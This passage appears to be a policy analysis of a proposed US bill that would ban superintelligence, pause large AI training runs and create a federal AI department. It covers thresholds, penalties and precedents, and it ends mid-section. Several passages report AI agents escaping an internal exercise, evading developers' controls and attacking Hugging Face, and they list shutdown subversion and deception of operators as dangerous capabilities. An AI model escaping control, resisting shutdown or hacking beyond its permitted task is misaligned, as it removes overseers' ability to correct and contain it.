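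Some dangerous systems may never come near the threshold. Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. As a precaution, its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as larger ones, but a year later he signed SB 53 with the same 10^26 figure.

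These objections are stronger against using compute as a permanent definition of danger than against using it temporarily to stop the largest projects. In late 2026, the models that have broken into test networks and escaped their developers' controls come from companies that train far above 10^25 operations. The threshold would therefore stop the work that most worries the sponsors, though less reliably each year the pause continued.

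## What would the Department of Artificial Intelligence do, and how long would the pause last?

The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could build the Department of Artificial Intelligence. Stan reports that the pause would end when the Department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and press accounts of the bill mention no deadline for either. New federal bodies usually open within a year, but their most important rules often take several years more, so the pause would probably last two to five years. The Department would then grant charters to companies, review their plans and approve each finished system.

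### One company's path to market

The company that had to stop a training run of 10^26 operations when the pause began would need a charter to restart it. Banks also need charters, and officials examine a bank's owners, managers and finances before they let it open. If AI charters worked the same way, officials would assess the company, for example on whether it could protect a model from thieves, rather than any particular model. Companies that sell advanced AI would need a charter too, so the requirement could reach cloud companies such as Amazon that rent out other developers' models.

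With its charter, the developer would submit a plan for the new model. Roll Call reported that the Department's rules would require such plans before development, but did not describe their contents. A useful plan would cover the amount of compute, the training data, the tests during training and the results that would make the developer stop. It could not list the finished model's abilities, because developers discover many of them only after training. It is also unclear whether the Department would have to approve the plan. If so, officials could refuse a risky project before any dangerous system existed. Otherwise, training could resume the day the developer submitted the plan.

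The Department would monitor models for dangerous capabilities during training, supervise the removal of those capabilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. These duties come from Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, so the wording in the bill text may differ. The summary's two examples of dangerous capabilities are subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. Inspectors could test for them using checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save partway through training.

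Removing an ability is much harder than finding it. Training a model to refuse requests leaves the ability underneath, so researchers have also tried "unlearning", which is extra training meant to erase knowledge. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several of these methods in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained the models on some of the erased facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other supposedly forgotten facts. The safer method is to leave out the dangerous material and retrain from scratch, which costs as much as the first attempt. Even that would not work well for hacking, since a model that understands software well enough to repair it can usually find ways to break into it. For some models, a developer could comply with an order to remove a capability only by scrapping the project.

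If the model passed, the developer would need final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call. This leaves a possible gap, because a company can use a model internally for months before selling it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal exercise, so a rule about public release would not have applied to them. Only the monitoring would cover internal use, so the Department would need inspectors with access to the company's computers, and the power to halt work immediately. The published descriptions do not mention that power.

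The Department would supervise the destruction of a model that turned out to be a superintelligence, which in practice means deleting files. The Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models built from customers' pictures. Inspectors can watch a company erase its servers, but they cannot prove that no other copy exists. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Destruction would also fail if the system had already copied itself elsewhere, one of the dangers the sponsors have in mind. The earlier stages of review therefore matter more than the power to destroy a model.

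### Who would run it

A cabinet-level department normally has a secretary whom the president nominates, the Senate confirms and the president can dismiss at any time. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the Department independent scientific and technical advice. No published description gives the board a vote on charters or approvals. The descriptions also omit the board's size, who would choose its members, and whether people with a financial interest in AI companies could serve. That last question is difficult because most people who have trained the largest models work for those companies or own shares in them.

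None of the accounts by Stan, Roll Call and Cappelletti mentions a budget, a hiring target or a right of appeal. Under general federal law, Congress would have to fund the Department, probably every year. A company could challenge a refusal in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make decisions, unless the bill ruled that out. Hiring would be a problem even with generous funding, because the top salary on the government's main pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, while leading AI companies pay some researchers millions of dollars a year.

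### How long would the pause last?

The condition for ending the pause became stricter in one respect between the two versions. The September 3 summary required the regulator to be "up and running", with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. According to Stan's description, the later documents require it to be "fully staffed". An agency can operate with many vacancies, and few federal agencies ever fill every position.

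The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the law that created it because it absorbed 22 existing agencies with their staff, offices and rules. The AI Department would have little to absorb. It would be more like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to police lenders. The CFPB took some staff and duties from other agencies but had to build much of its organization from scratch.

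Writing the rules would probably take longer than opening the offices. An agency normally drafts a rule, sends it to the White House for review, publishes it, invites comments for a month or two, answers the significant ones and issues a final version. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced the development of 16 significant rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The rules took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14.

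| Precedent | Start and finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | Law signed November 2002, most agencies moved in March 2003 | 3 months |
| Department of Education | Law signed October 1979, opened May 1980 | 6½ months |
| CFPB | Law signed July 2010, opened July 2011 | 1 year |
| CFPB's main mortgage-lending rule | Law signed July 2010, rule issued January 2013 | 2½ years |
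| Rules in the GAO's study | Start of work to final rule | About 4 years on average |

If the AI Department took as long as the CFPB did with its mortgage rule, the pause would last two and a half years. If it took six months to open and then worked at the average pace in the GAO's study, the pause would last four and a half years. The CFPB had a legal deadline and was regulating mortgages, which officials had understood for decades. The AI Department would have to write tests for abilities that researchers are still learning to measure.

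Congress could shorten this by ordering emergency rules, which agencies can issue before they take comments. It did so in October 2006, when it gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to write security rules for chemical plants, and the department published them the following April. High-risk plants then had to submit security plans for approval. In 2013 the GAO estimated that officials would need another seven to nine years to finish reviewing the plans already in the queue. Fewer companies would apply to the AI Department, perhaps a few dozen, but the pause could still formally end before any developer had a charter.

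A pause of four and a half years would also weaken the compute threshold. If training methods kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a model trained legally with just under 10^25 operations at the end of the pause could match one that would have needed about 10^27 at the start.

### Could an opposed administration control the timing?

Trump would be unlikely to sign the bill. Roll Call reported that he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI in his September speech at the United Nations. But Congress could override his veto, and he would then appoint the Department's leaders. An opponent of the bill could also appoint them if a president signed it and then lost the next election.

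Opponents of an agency have often tried to weaken it by leaving its top job empty. In 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would confirm no one to run the CFPB until Congress changed its structure, and the bureau had no confirmed director until July 2013. Meanwhile, many of the companies it was meant to regulate carried on as before. At the AI Department, vacancies would hurt the companies, because the pause could not end without staff. Leaving jobs unfilled would therefore be more useful to a president or Senate majority that wanted a permanent pause than to a president who wanted faster AI development.

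Companies could ask a court to order the Department to act, since the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". Judges are reluctant to do this when Congress has set no deadline, and they cannot make the Senate confirm a secretary or make Congress fund the Department.

An administration that disliked the bill would be more likely to end the pause early with weak rules. The published condition is that the rules be clear, which they could be without being strict. A secretary could decide that 60 people were a full staff and promise a charter to every company that filled in a form. Staffing is easy to change. In 2025, the Trump administration cut the Department of Education's staff by about half, and the Supreme Court let the layoffs go ahead while lawsuits continued.

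Safety groups could sue over weak rules, and such suits sometimes succeed. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's cancellation of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because officials had not given adequate reasons. But a group has to show that the rule harms its members, which is hard when the harm is a future catastrophe. Developers could also resume training while the case went on.

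An administration could also leave the pause in place but not enforce it. Trump did this with a 2024 law that banned TikTok from January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. He told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and extended the instruction several times, and the app kept operating for the rest of the year without a sale. AI developers might be more cautious, because federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges and the next administration could prosecute them.

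Congress could close most of these routes by specifying in the bill a minimum number of staff and what the rules must cover, or by having the Advisory Board certify that the staff and rules were adequate. It would also need to set a deadline to prevent an endless pause. The hardest part of the design is deciding what should happen if the government missed that deadline. Ending the pause automatically would reward an administration for doing nothing, but continuing it would punish companies for the government's failure.

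### How its powers compare

The federal government already has an office that tests advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration founded it within the Commerce Department's standards agency in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it examine models before and after release. CAISI relies on such agreements and cannot license developers. A House discussion draft would formally establish the center within the Commerce Department, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

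The Department's powers would be closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. Under one NRC procedure, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating license before it runs one. The AI bill would similarly require a plan before development and approval before release. The reasons are similar too, since a reactor can endanger people before anyone buys its electricity.

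| | CAISI | Department of Artificial Intelligence, as described | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before building | Only if the developer agrees | Developer must submit a plan | Company must obtain a permit |
| Power to block use | None | Can refuse public release | Can refuse an operating license |
| Continuing checks | By agreement | Monitoring throughout a system's life | Inspectors based at each plant |
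| Leadership | A director within the Commerce Department | Presumably a secretary | Five commissioners, no more than three from one party |
| Outside experts | No formal role in approvals | Advisory Board | A committee that reports publicly on reactor applications |

The NRC is better protected from political pressure than a cabinet department would be, because its commissioners serve fixed, staggered terms. But Trump still dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The public reports of the NRC's expert committee may be a better safeguard to copy. If the AI board had to publish its opinion of each model, a secretary who approved a dangerous one would have to explain why.

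The nuclear comparison also shows how slow licensing can be. Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 to build and run two new reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the NRC granted the licenses in February 2012. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-4 for a review of that length when it released the model in March 2023, the review would still have been under way when the company released GPT-6 Astra. The Department's reviews would also be harder in one respect, because nobody can yet calculate what a model will be able to do the way engineers can calculate how hot a reactor core will get if a pump fails.

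### Does AI need its own regulator?

The main official statement of the case against a dedicated AI regulator is the G20 Carolina Principles, which the group of large economies adopted at the start of September. In them, the G20 advises governments to use each sector's existing rules rather than create regulators specifically for AI, according to *US AI Policy Whiplash* (Nair, 2026), an apparently machine-written analysis on the news site Forkast. All 20 members endorsed the principles, which are not binding. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that governments need not respond to each new technology as if they had never faced anything like it.

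This advice suits most uses of AI, but not the danger that the bill addresses. The Food and Drug Administration knows more about medical devices than an AI department would, and highway regulators know more about cars, so a second review by an AI department would add cost and little safety. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not a medical device, a car or a financial product, and no sector's regulator had approved the exercise or could have refused it.

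Existing departments could take on that job, however, and several bills would give them parts of it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy run a program to collect data on AI risks (PYMNTS, 2025). The department already runs nuclear-weapons laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act is much weaker because the guidelines it would produce are voluntary, according to Common Dreams.

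Using an existing department is the best alternative to the sponsors' design, because it would save the months needed to set up a new one and could shorten the pause. But AI would compete for attention with the department's other work. Like Sanders and Casar's bill, a House bill introduced in June would create a separate department, called the Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence. It went to committee the same day, and FastDemocracy's *HR 9323* (2026) shows no later action.

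Economists have a different objection, which applies wherever Congress puts the licensing power. Companies that hold licenses can use the system to keep competitors out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American cities, let no new major carrier into the market between 1938 and 1978. AI charters could protect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same way, since those companies can afford lawyers and long delays. The compute threshold limits this risk for small developers, but a new company trying to challenge the leaders would eventually have to cross it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added to the suspicion that licensing would favor the leaders when he asked senators in 2023 to create an agency to license the most capable models, though he also said that the rules should spare small companies.

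Casar argues for a regulator by pointing to how little oversight AI has. In early September he told an interviewer, in a clip titled *Dem Rep. Casar* on Grabien, that Congress and the president had "essentially done nothing" while companies admitted that their models had escaped human control. When he announced the bill, he called advanced AI "less regulated than the average food truck". Most American cities do require a food truck to get a permit and pass an inspection before it opens, while no federal agency has to inspect an AI model before its release. But a health inspector can check a refrigerator's temperature against a limit already in the rules, whereas the Department would have to develop both the tests and the limits for AI.

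That difficulty is also a reason to have an agency. The bill's definitions require someone to judge whether a system could overpower humanity or deceive its operators, and a prosecutor or jury could not do that without expert help. If every department hired its own specialists, each would have too few. Without a competent examiner, the ban would depend on companies reporting themselves, and they would have a strong reason to understate what their products can do.

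The White House has begun building its own alternative. It set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six leading AI developers, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Under the plan, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders form a self-regulatory organization to set safety and security standards. This organization could start work sooner than a new department and draw on the people who know the models best.

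Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is too sweeping, because American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory organization that writes rules, inspects firms and expels offenders. It works largely because federal law requires most brokers to join and the Securities and Exchange Commission can reject its rules and overturn its penalties. An AI version would also need mandatory membership, so that developers couldn't leave when they disliked a ruling, and a government agency able to check the organization's work.

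## Who could be punished, and how?

A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that did so. Executives and senior engineers would run the greatest risk. Investors and people who download models could also face charges under the rule on precursor characteristics. The number of people prosecutors could convict would depend largely on what they had to prove a defendant knew. Neither the September 3 summary nor the press accounts of the bill text mentions a required state of mind, so judges might have to supply one.

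### Which acts count

Sanders and Casar's summary includes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause. Federal law has no general crime of attempt, so Congress has to criminalize attempts separately for each offense. When it does, prosecutors usually have to prove that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step toward it. A company that spent a billion dollars trying to build a superintelligence could therefore be guilty even if it failed. Some companies have announced this goal in their names. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called his next company Safe Superintelligence, and Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, although a defense lawyer would say these names are marketing.

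Circumvention is harder to define. Banking law offers a model. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits up a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime. A developer who divided a training run of 10^26 operations among 12 shell companies, each below the threshold, would be doing much the same thing. But a developer who stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations because the limit is 10^25 has obeyed the law. The bill needs wording that separates the two cases, such as a test of whether the pieces end up in one system.

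The table applies the four verbs that Reason quotes from the precursor rule to the people around an AI company.

| Person | Possible offense | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive who orders a training run | Developing | Did not know what the model could do |
| Engineer who works on the run | Developing, or helping others to | Saw only a small part of the project |
| Investor who buys new shares from the company | Funding | Did not know the money would pay for a banned system |
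| Investor who buys existing shares on the stock market | Probably none | The money goes to the previous owner |
| Person who downloads an open-weight model | Possessing | Did not know it had a listed ability |
| Business that builds a product on someone else's model | Deploying | Relied on the developer's assurances |
| Ordinary subscriber | Funding, on a very broad reading | Bought a service and holds no copy |

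Before the bill's text came out, Gizmodo took the prison term to apply to the individuals in charge. The personal blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) adds the researchers who build the systems. The term probably does apply to them even if the bill never mentions them, because a general federal statute lets prosecutors treat anyone who intentionally helps with a crime as if they had committed it.

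Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows who might go to prison in practice. In 2017, a US court sentenced James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months and Oliver Schmidt, a manager, to seven years. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he was in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the US.

### Twenty years is a maximum

Cappelletti reports that the bill allows up to 20 years in prison "in some cases", which suggests that other violations carry less, but no published account lists any shorter sentences. Under the September 3 summary, a developer who trained an ordinary model 1% past the compute threshold would face the same possible sentence as someone who deliberately built a machine able to destroy humanity.

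Judges could distinguish between them when sentencing. Under general federal sentencing law, a crime with a 20-year maximum and no minimum can end in probation. Even serious offenders often serve far less than the maximum. A jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, on four fraud counts that each carried up to 20 years, and the judge gave her 11 years and three months in total. Courts could also fine offenders under general law, normally up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization, or up to twice what the crime made or cost others if that is more.

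Congress could instead write the distinction into the bill, as it did in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires executives to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so willfully. In federal criminal law, "knowingly" usually means that the defendant knew the relevant facts, while "willfully" usually means that they also knew they were breaking the law.

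### Is the penalty similar to the one for nuclear weapons?

Sanders and Casar's comparison with the penalties for "unlawfully developing nuclear weapons" is only partly accurate. Two nuclear statutes have a maximum sentence of 20 years, but the main law against building a bomb has a minimum of 25.

| Offense | Statute | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly helping to develop, make or possess an atomic weapon | 42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272(b) | 25 years to life |
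| Willfully building or running a reactor without a license | 42 U.S.C. 2131 and 2272(a) | Up to 10 years, or life if the aim is to harm the US or help a foreign nation |
| Handling nuclear material without authority in ways likely to cause death or serious damage | 18 U.S.C. 831 | Up to 20 years, or life in some cases involving death or serious injury |
| Helping the nuclear weapons program of a foreign terrorist power | 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Up to 20 years |
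| Developing or possessing a radiological weapon without authority | 18 U.S.C. 832(c) | Up to life |
| Breaking the ban or the pause | September 3 summary | Up to 20 years |

The sponsors' wording best fits section 832(a), which concerns weapons programs but covers only those run by terrorist groups or by states that sponsor such groups. Someone who built a superintelligence would face a much lighter sentence than someone who built an atomic bomb. The pause is more like the rule against unlicensed reactors, but the maximum sentence for violating the pause would be twice as long as for building such a reactor, unless the reactor's builder meant to harm the US or help another country.

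The definitions differ even more than the prison sentences. The Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon by its main purpose, which is to be a weapon or help develop one, so nobody builds one by accident. The AI bill defines banned systems by what they can do, which developers often learn only after training. Nuclear law is therefore a reasonable precedent for punishing people who try to build something catastrophic, but it gives little guidance on those who build it unintentionally.

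### How a federal court could dissolve a company

Dissolution, unlike a fine, puts a company out of business. A court would typically appoint a receiver to sell the company's assets, pay its creditors and give anything left to the shareholders. MeriTalk describes the penalty as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter, the document with which a state creates a corporation. The charter is separate from the Department's permission to build AI.

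Most large American companies get that document from Delaware, whose attorney general can already ask a court to revoke it if a company abuses its powers. Congress cannot order Delaware officials to do this, but it can regulate interstate business itself, and valid federal law overrides state law. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 let the Securities and Exchange Commission break up the companies that controlled chains of electric and gas utilities. In *American Power & Light Co. v. SEC* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld orders to dissolve two state-chartered companies under that law. Federal racketeering law also lets judges dissolve an enterprise, provided they protect the rights of innocent people. A challenge based only on states' rights would probably fail.

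Using dissolution sensibly would be harder. A company is generally guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even against orders. A single reckless engineer could therefore put a whole company at risk. For Google, that includes a search engine, a mobile operating system and an email service that billions of people use. A judge could limit the order to a subsidiary if the AI work took place in one. Ganglani describes dissolution as the maximum penalty for companies, which would leave judges free to impose a milder one.

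Dissolution is also nearly impossible to reverse. Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with about 85,000 staff worldwide, collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

Closing a company would not remove its technology either. The receiver would hold valuable chips and model files, and the researchers could join a competitor. The court would have to separately order the destruction of any banned model to prevent the receiver from selling it.

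### A company that knows what it is building

Suppose that during the pause, the head of a company called Tamarack orders a training run of 10^27 operations. She emails her board that the goal is a system that beats people at everything. Two safety researchers warn her in writing that this is illegal, and she tells them to continue.

The easiest charge for prosecutors would be breaking the pause. They could prove the size of the run from chip records and electricity bills, without asking a jury to decide what superintelligence is. The email would support a second charge of attempting to build it.

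Tamarack's lawyers would probably argue that the bill is too vague. Under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, a court can strike down a criminal law if it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is so unclear that police and prosecutors can make up the rules themselves. The argument would do little to help Tamarack, because a limit of 10^25 operations is precise, and courts generally do not let a defendant whose own conduct is clearly illegal challenge the law because it might be unclear to someone else.

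The chief executive would be the main defendant. Directors who read the email and approved the money could also face charges, but a technician who replaced broken chips without knowing about the plan probably would not. The two researchers are in a more awkward position because, if they kept working on the model, their warnings would prove they knew the project was illegal. A fair law would protect employees who object and report the project, or at least give them a clear way to stop taking part.

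### A team that finds out afterward

Suppose a team of 12 trains a model to find and repair software bugs, using 5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the pause's threshold. After training, the team discovers that the model can get around restrictions and hack into computers, which is one of the listed precursor characteristics. The team did not want that ability and had no particular reason to expect it.

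*Staples v. United States* (1994) would probably protect the team from conviction for the training itself. Harold Staples was charged with possessing an unregistered machine gun because his rifle could fire automatically, and he said he had not known that it could. Although the statute did not mention knowledge, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the feature that made the gun illegal. One reason was that the crime carried up to ten years in prison, and that reason is stronger when the maximum is 20 years.

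Prosecutors might reply that advanced AI is so dangerous that its makers should bear the risk of mistakes. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *United States v. Park* (1975), upholding the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse without proof that he had meant to break the law. But he was fined a total of $250, and courts have been far less willing to imprison people for years on that basis.

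Once the test results arrive, the team knows what it has, and possessing it is an offense. Deleting the model that evening would be the safest response, but it would also destroy evidence that other developers could use to avoid the same result. If the team kept the model for a week to study what went wrong, it would be relying on a prosecutor not to bring charges. A short grace period, with a duty to notify the Department and secure the model, would solve most of this problem.

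Vagueness is a more serious objection here than in Tamarack's case. Before training, a careful team would ask a lawyer whether the project was legal. The lawyer would have to predict which abilities the model would develop, then decide whether any "could lead to" superintelligence. Developers have for years used hyperparameter search, in which software tries many training settings and keeps the best, and Ganglani notes that this is a weak form of self-improvement.

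In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a type of crime posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime, estimate its risk and then decide how much risk was too much. The bill's phrase "could lead to" leaves room for similar guesswork. The bill would be easier to defend in court if only the six listed characteristics counted and each had a test, such as a score on a specified hacking exercise.

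A knowledge requirement would also help. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the 1986 drug law on "substantially similar" chemicals. It held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew either that the drug was illegal or what features made it so, and noted that such requirements reduce the problem of vagueness. If Congress wrote "knowingly" into the AI bill, it would protect the bug-repair team, still let prosecutors easily convict Tamarack's chief executive, and make the law more likely to survive in court.

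### Systems that already exist

The Constitution forbids Congress to punish an act that was legal when someone did it. If the bug-repair team had finished training a year before the bill became law, nobody could go to prison for that training, but possessing the model afterward would be a separate act. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against possessing alcohol, even though the owner had bought the alcohol legally before the law existed. Under the precursor rule, the owner of an old model could likewise become a criminal by keeping it. It would also be illegal to continue a training run after the pause began, even if the run had started earlier.

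Congress avoided this problem when it banned new machine guns for civilians in 1986 by letting people keep the ones they already legally owned. The same exemption in the AI bill would remove most of the precursor rule's immediate effect, since the models that most worry Sanders and Casar already exist. A deadline for deleting or surrendering old models would suit their aims better. Companies might demand compensation for the loss, but the precedents are discouraging. In 1887 the Supreme Court refused to make Kansas compensate a brewer whose business lost most of its value under the state's ban on alcohol.

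### Would prison deter people when fines do not?

Ganglani argues that prison deters people where fines do not, because a particular person serves the sentence. A leading AI company could absorb the fines in other AI laws and bills. The blog post contrasts the bill with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide revenue, but that limit applies to banned uses such as social scoring. For developers of general-purpose models, the limit is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would fine violators at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would pay less than 1% of its revenue for a full year of violations.

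The threat of prison also changes the incentives inside a company. An executive who wins the race to superintelligence could become very rich, while the shareholders pay most of any fine. The executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or an insurer. Engineers might also refuse to work on an illegal project, and a large training run needs many of them.

Research on deterrence supports this argument only in part. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin's review of evidence on crime in general, concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters much more than the length of the sentence. *What Works?* (2016), a review of corporate crime studies by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, found the clearest effects where authorities combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties. A two-year sentence with inspectors in every large data center would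 probably deter more people than a 20-year sentence without them. The threat of prison is also weaker against people who believe that a rival will build superintelligence anyway, or that superintelligence will cure most diseases.

Critics of criminal liability can argue that it would drive research abroad. Scientists have moved over less than the threat of prosecution. Roger Pedersen, a stem-cell researcher in California, left for Cambridge in 2001 because Britain offered more support for work that the US government was reluctant to fund. But computers would be much harder to move than researchers, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the US had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked. Congress could also apply the ban to Americans who work overseas, as it does with atomic weapons. The risk of losing researchers is real, but a large fine or a strict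 license would also create some of that risk.

A better objection is that the bill could discourage companies from testing their models and reporting the results, which would undermine its own safety goals. AI companies now publish results showing that their models can hack or deceive. Under the precursor rule, publishing such a result could amount to admitting a crime. Companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so investigators could demand their test records. If prosecutors had to prove knowledge, some managers would decide not to run the tests. Judges can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed the fact was probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it, so a manager who merely cut the testing budget might escape conviction.

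Other fields protect those who report their own violations. American pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, unless a crime or an accident was involved. The Justice Department offers immunity to the first company in a price-fixing cartel to report it and cooperate. A similar protection for AI could cover developers who reported a dangerous ability within a few days, secured the model and let inspectors examine it. It should not cover Tamarack's chief executive, who ignored a warning and carried on. The published descriptions of the bill mention no such protection, and adding it would only slightly weaken the deterrence the sponsors want.

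## How does the bill differ from earlier calls to stop superintelligence?

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and send violators to prison. None of its four best-known predecessors would have done either. Two were open letters without legal force, and two were Senate bills that stalled in committee. Only the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition, with conditions for lifting it.

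| Proposal | Who proposed it | What it would stop | When the restriction would end | Who would enforce it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, with more than 1,000 early signatories | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | AI labs, or governments if the labs did not act | The leading labs carried on |
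| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, with more than 71,000 signatures | Development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not specified | Sanders quoted it in S. 4214 |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Release of models above 10^26 operations if the developer refuses federal testing | When the developer cooperates; the program expires after seven years unless Congress renews it | Department of Energy | Stalled in committee; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
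| S. 4214, March 2026 | Sanders, with Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Construction and upgrading of AI data centers | When Congress passes the required safeguards and expressly ends the moratorium | Departments of Energy and Commerce | No progress by May 2026 |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, and temporarily all advanced AI development | Ban: never. Pause: when the Department has a full staff and clear rules | Department of Artificial Intelligence and the courts | Introduced as S. 5493 |

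### What each proposal would stop

The 2023 letter asked every AI lab to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The Sanders–Casar pause starts at nearly the same point, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the bill's threshold. But the bill sets its limit by training compute rather than by how powerful a system is. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on most standard tests with a third of the compute that the bill allows, so it would have fallen under the letter's pause but not the bill's. The bill's pause is easier to enforce because the letter gave no way to measure power.

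The 2025 statement concerns a more distant technology. Its organizers define superintelligence as AI that can outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks", according to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The Sanders–Casar bill, as the press describes it, sets no such standard, so a model that beat typical adults at most tasks but lost to specialists could be illegal under the bill and acceptable to everyone who signed the statement. The statement also does not ask for a pause on weaker systems or a ban on precursor characteristics.

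S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would stop much less. It would require developers to take part in a testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights (the parameters) on request. A developer that complied could release its model even if the model failed every test, because the energy secretary could not block the release. The duty to cooperate would begin as early as the start of a training run, and a developer that refused would be fined even if it never released the model. But officials could not restrict a model's use inside the company, so they could not have stopped the internal exercise from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

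S. 2938 would mainly produce advice. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering licensing requirements and possibly a new agency. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. Sanders and Casar would have Congress answer these questions now, rather than have officials study them first, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose.

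The Sanders–Casar bill probably adapts its definition of superintelligence from S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's earlier bill. S. 2938 covers AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" certain traits, and the September 3 summary of the Sanders–Casar bill repeats that phrase almost exactly. But S. 2938 counts a system as superintelligence only if it has all three traits: it can operate on its own for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, outperforming people in most domains is enough, and the precursor rule bans any system that can modify its own functions. Hawley and Blumenthal used their definition only to tell officials what to study, so its breadth mattered less.

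Sanders's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, restricts data centers instead of models. It covers sites that developers use to build or run AI at scale, and other sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Existing data centers could keep operating, so companies could still train large models in them. A 20-megawatt site can run roughly 14,000 H100 chips, enough to perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks. The moratorium would, however, limit how much larger the models could become.

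### Why the earlier proposals changed so little

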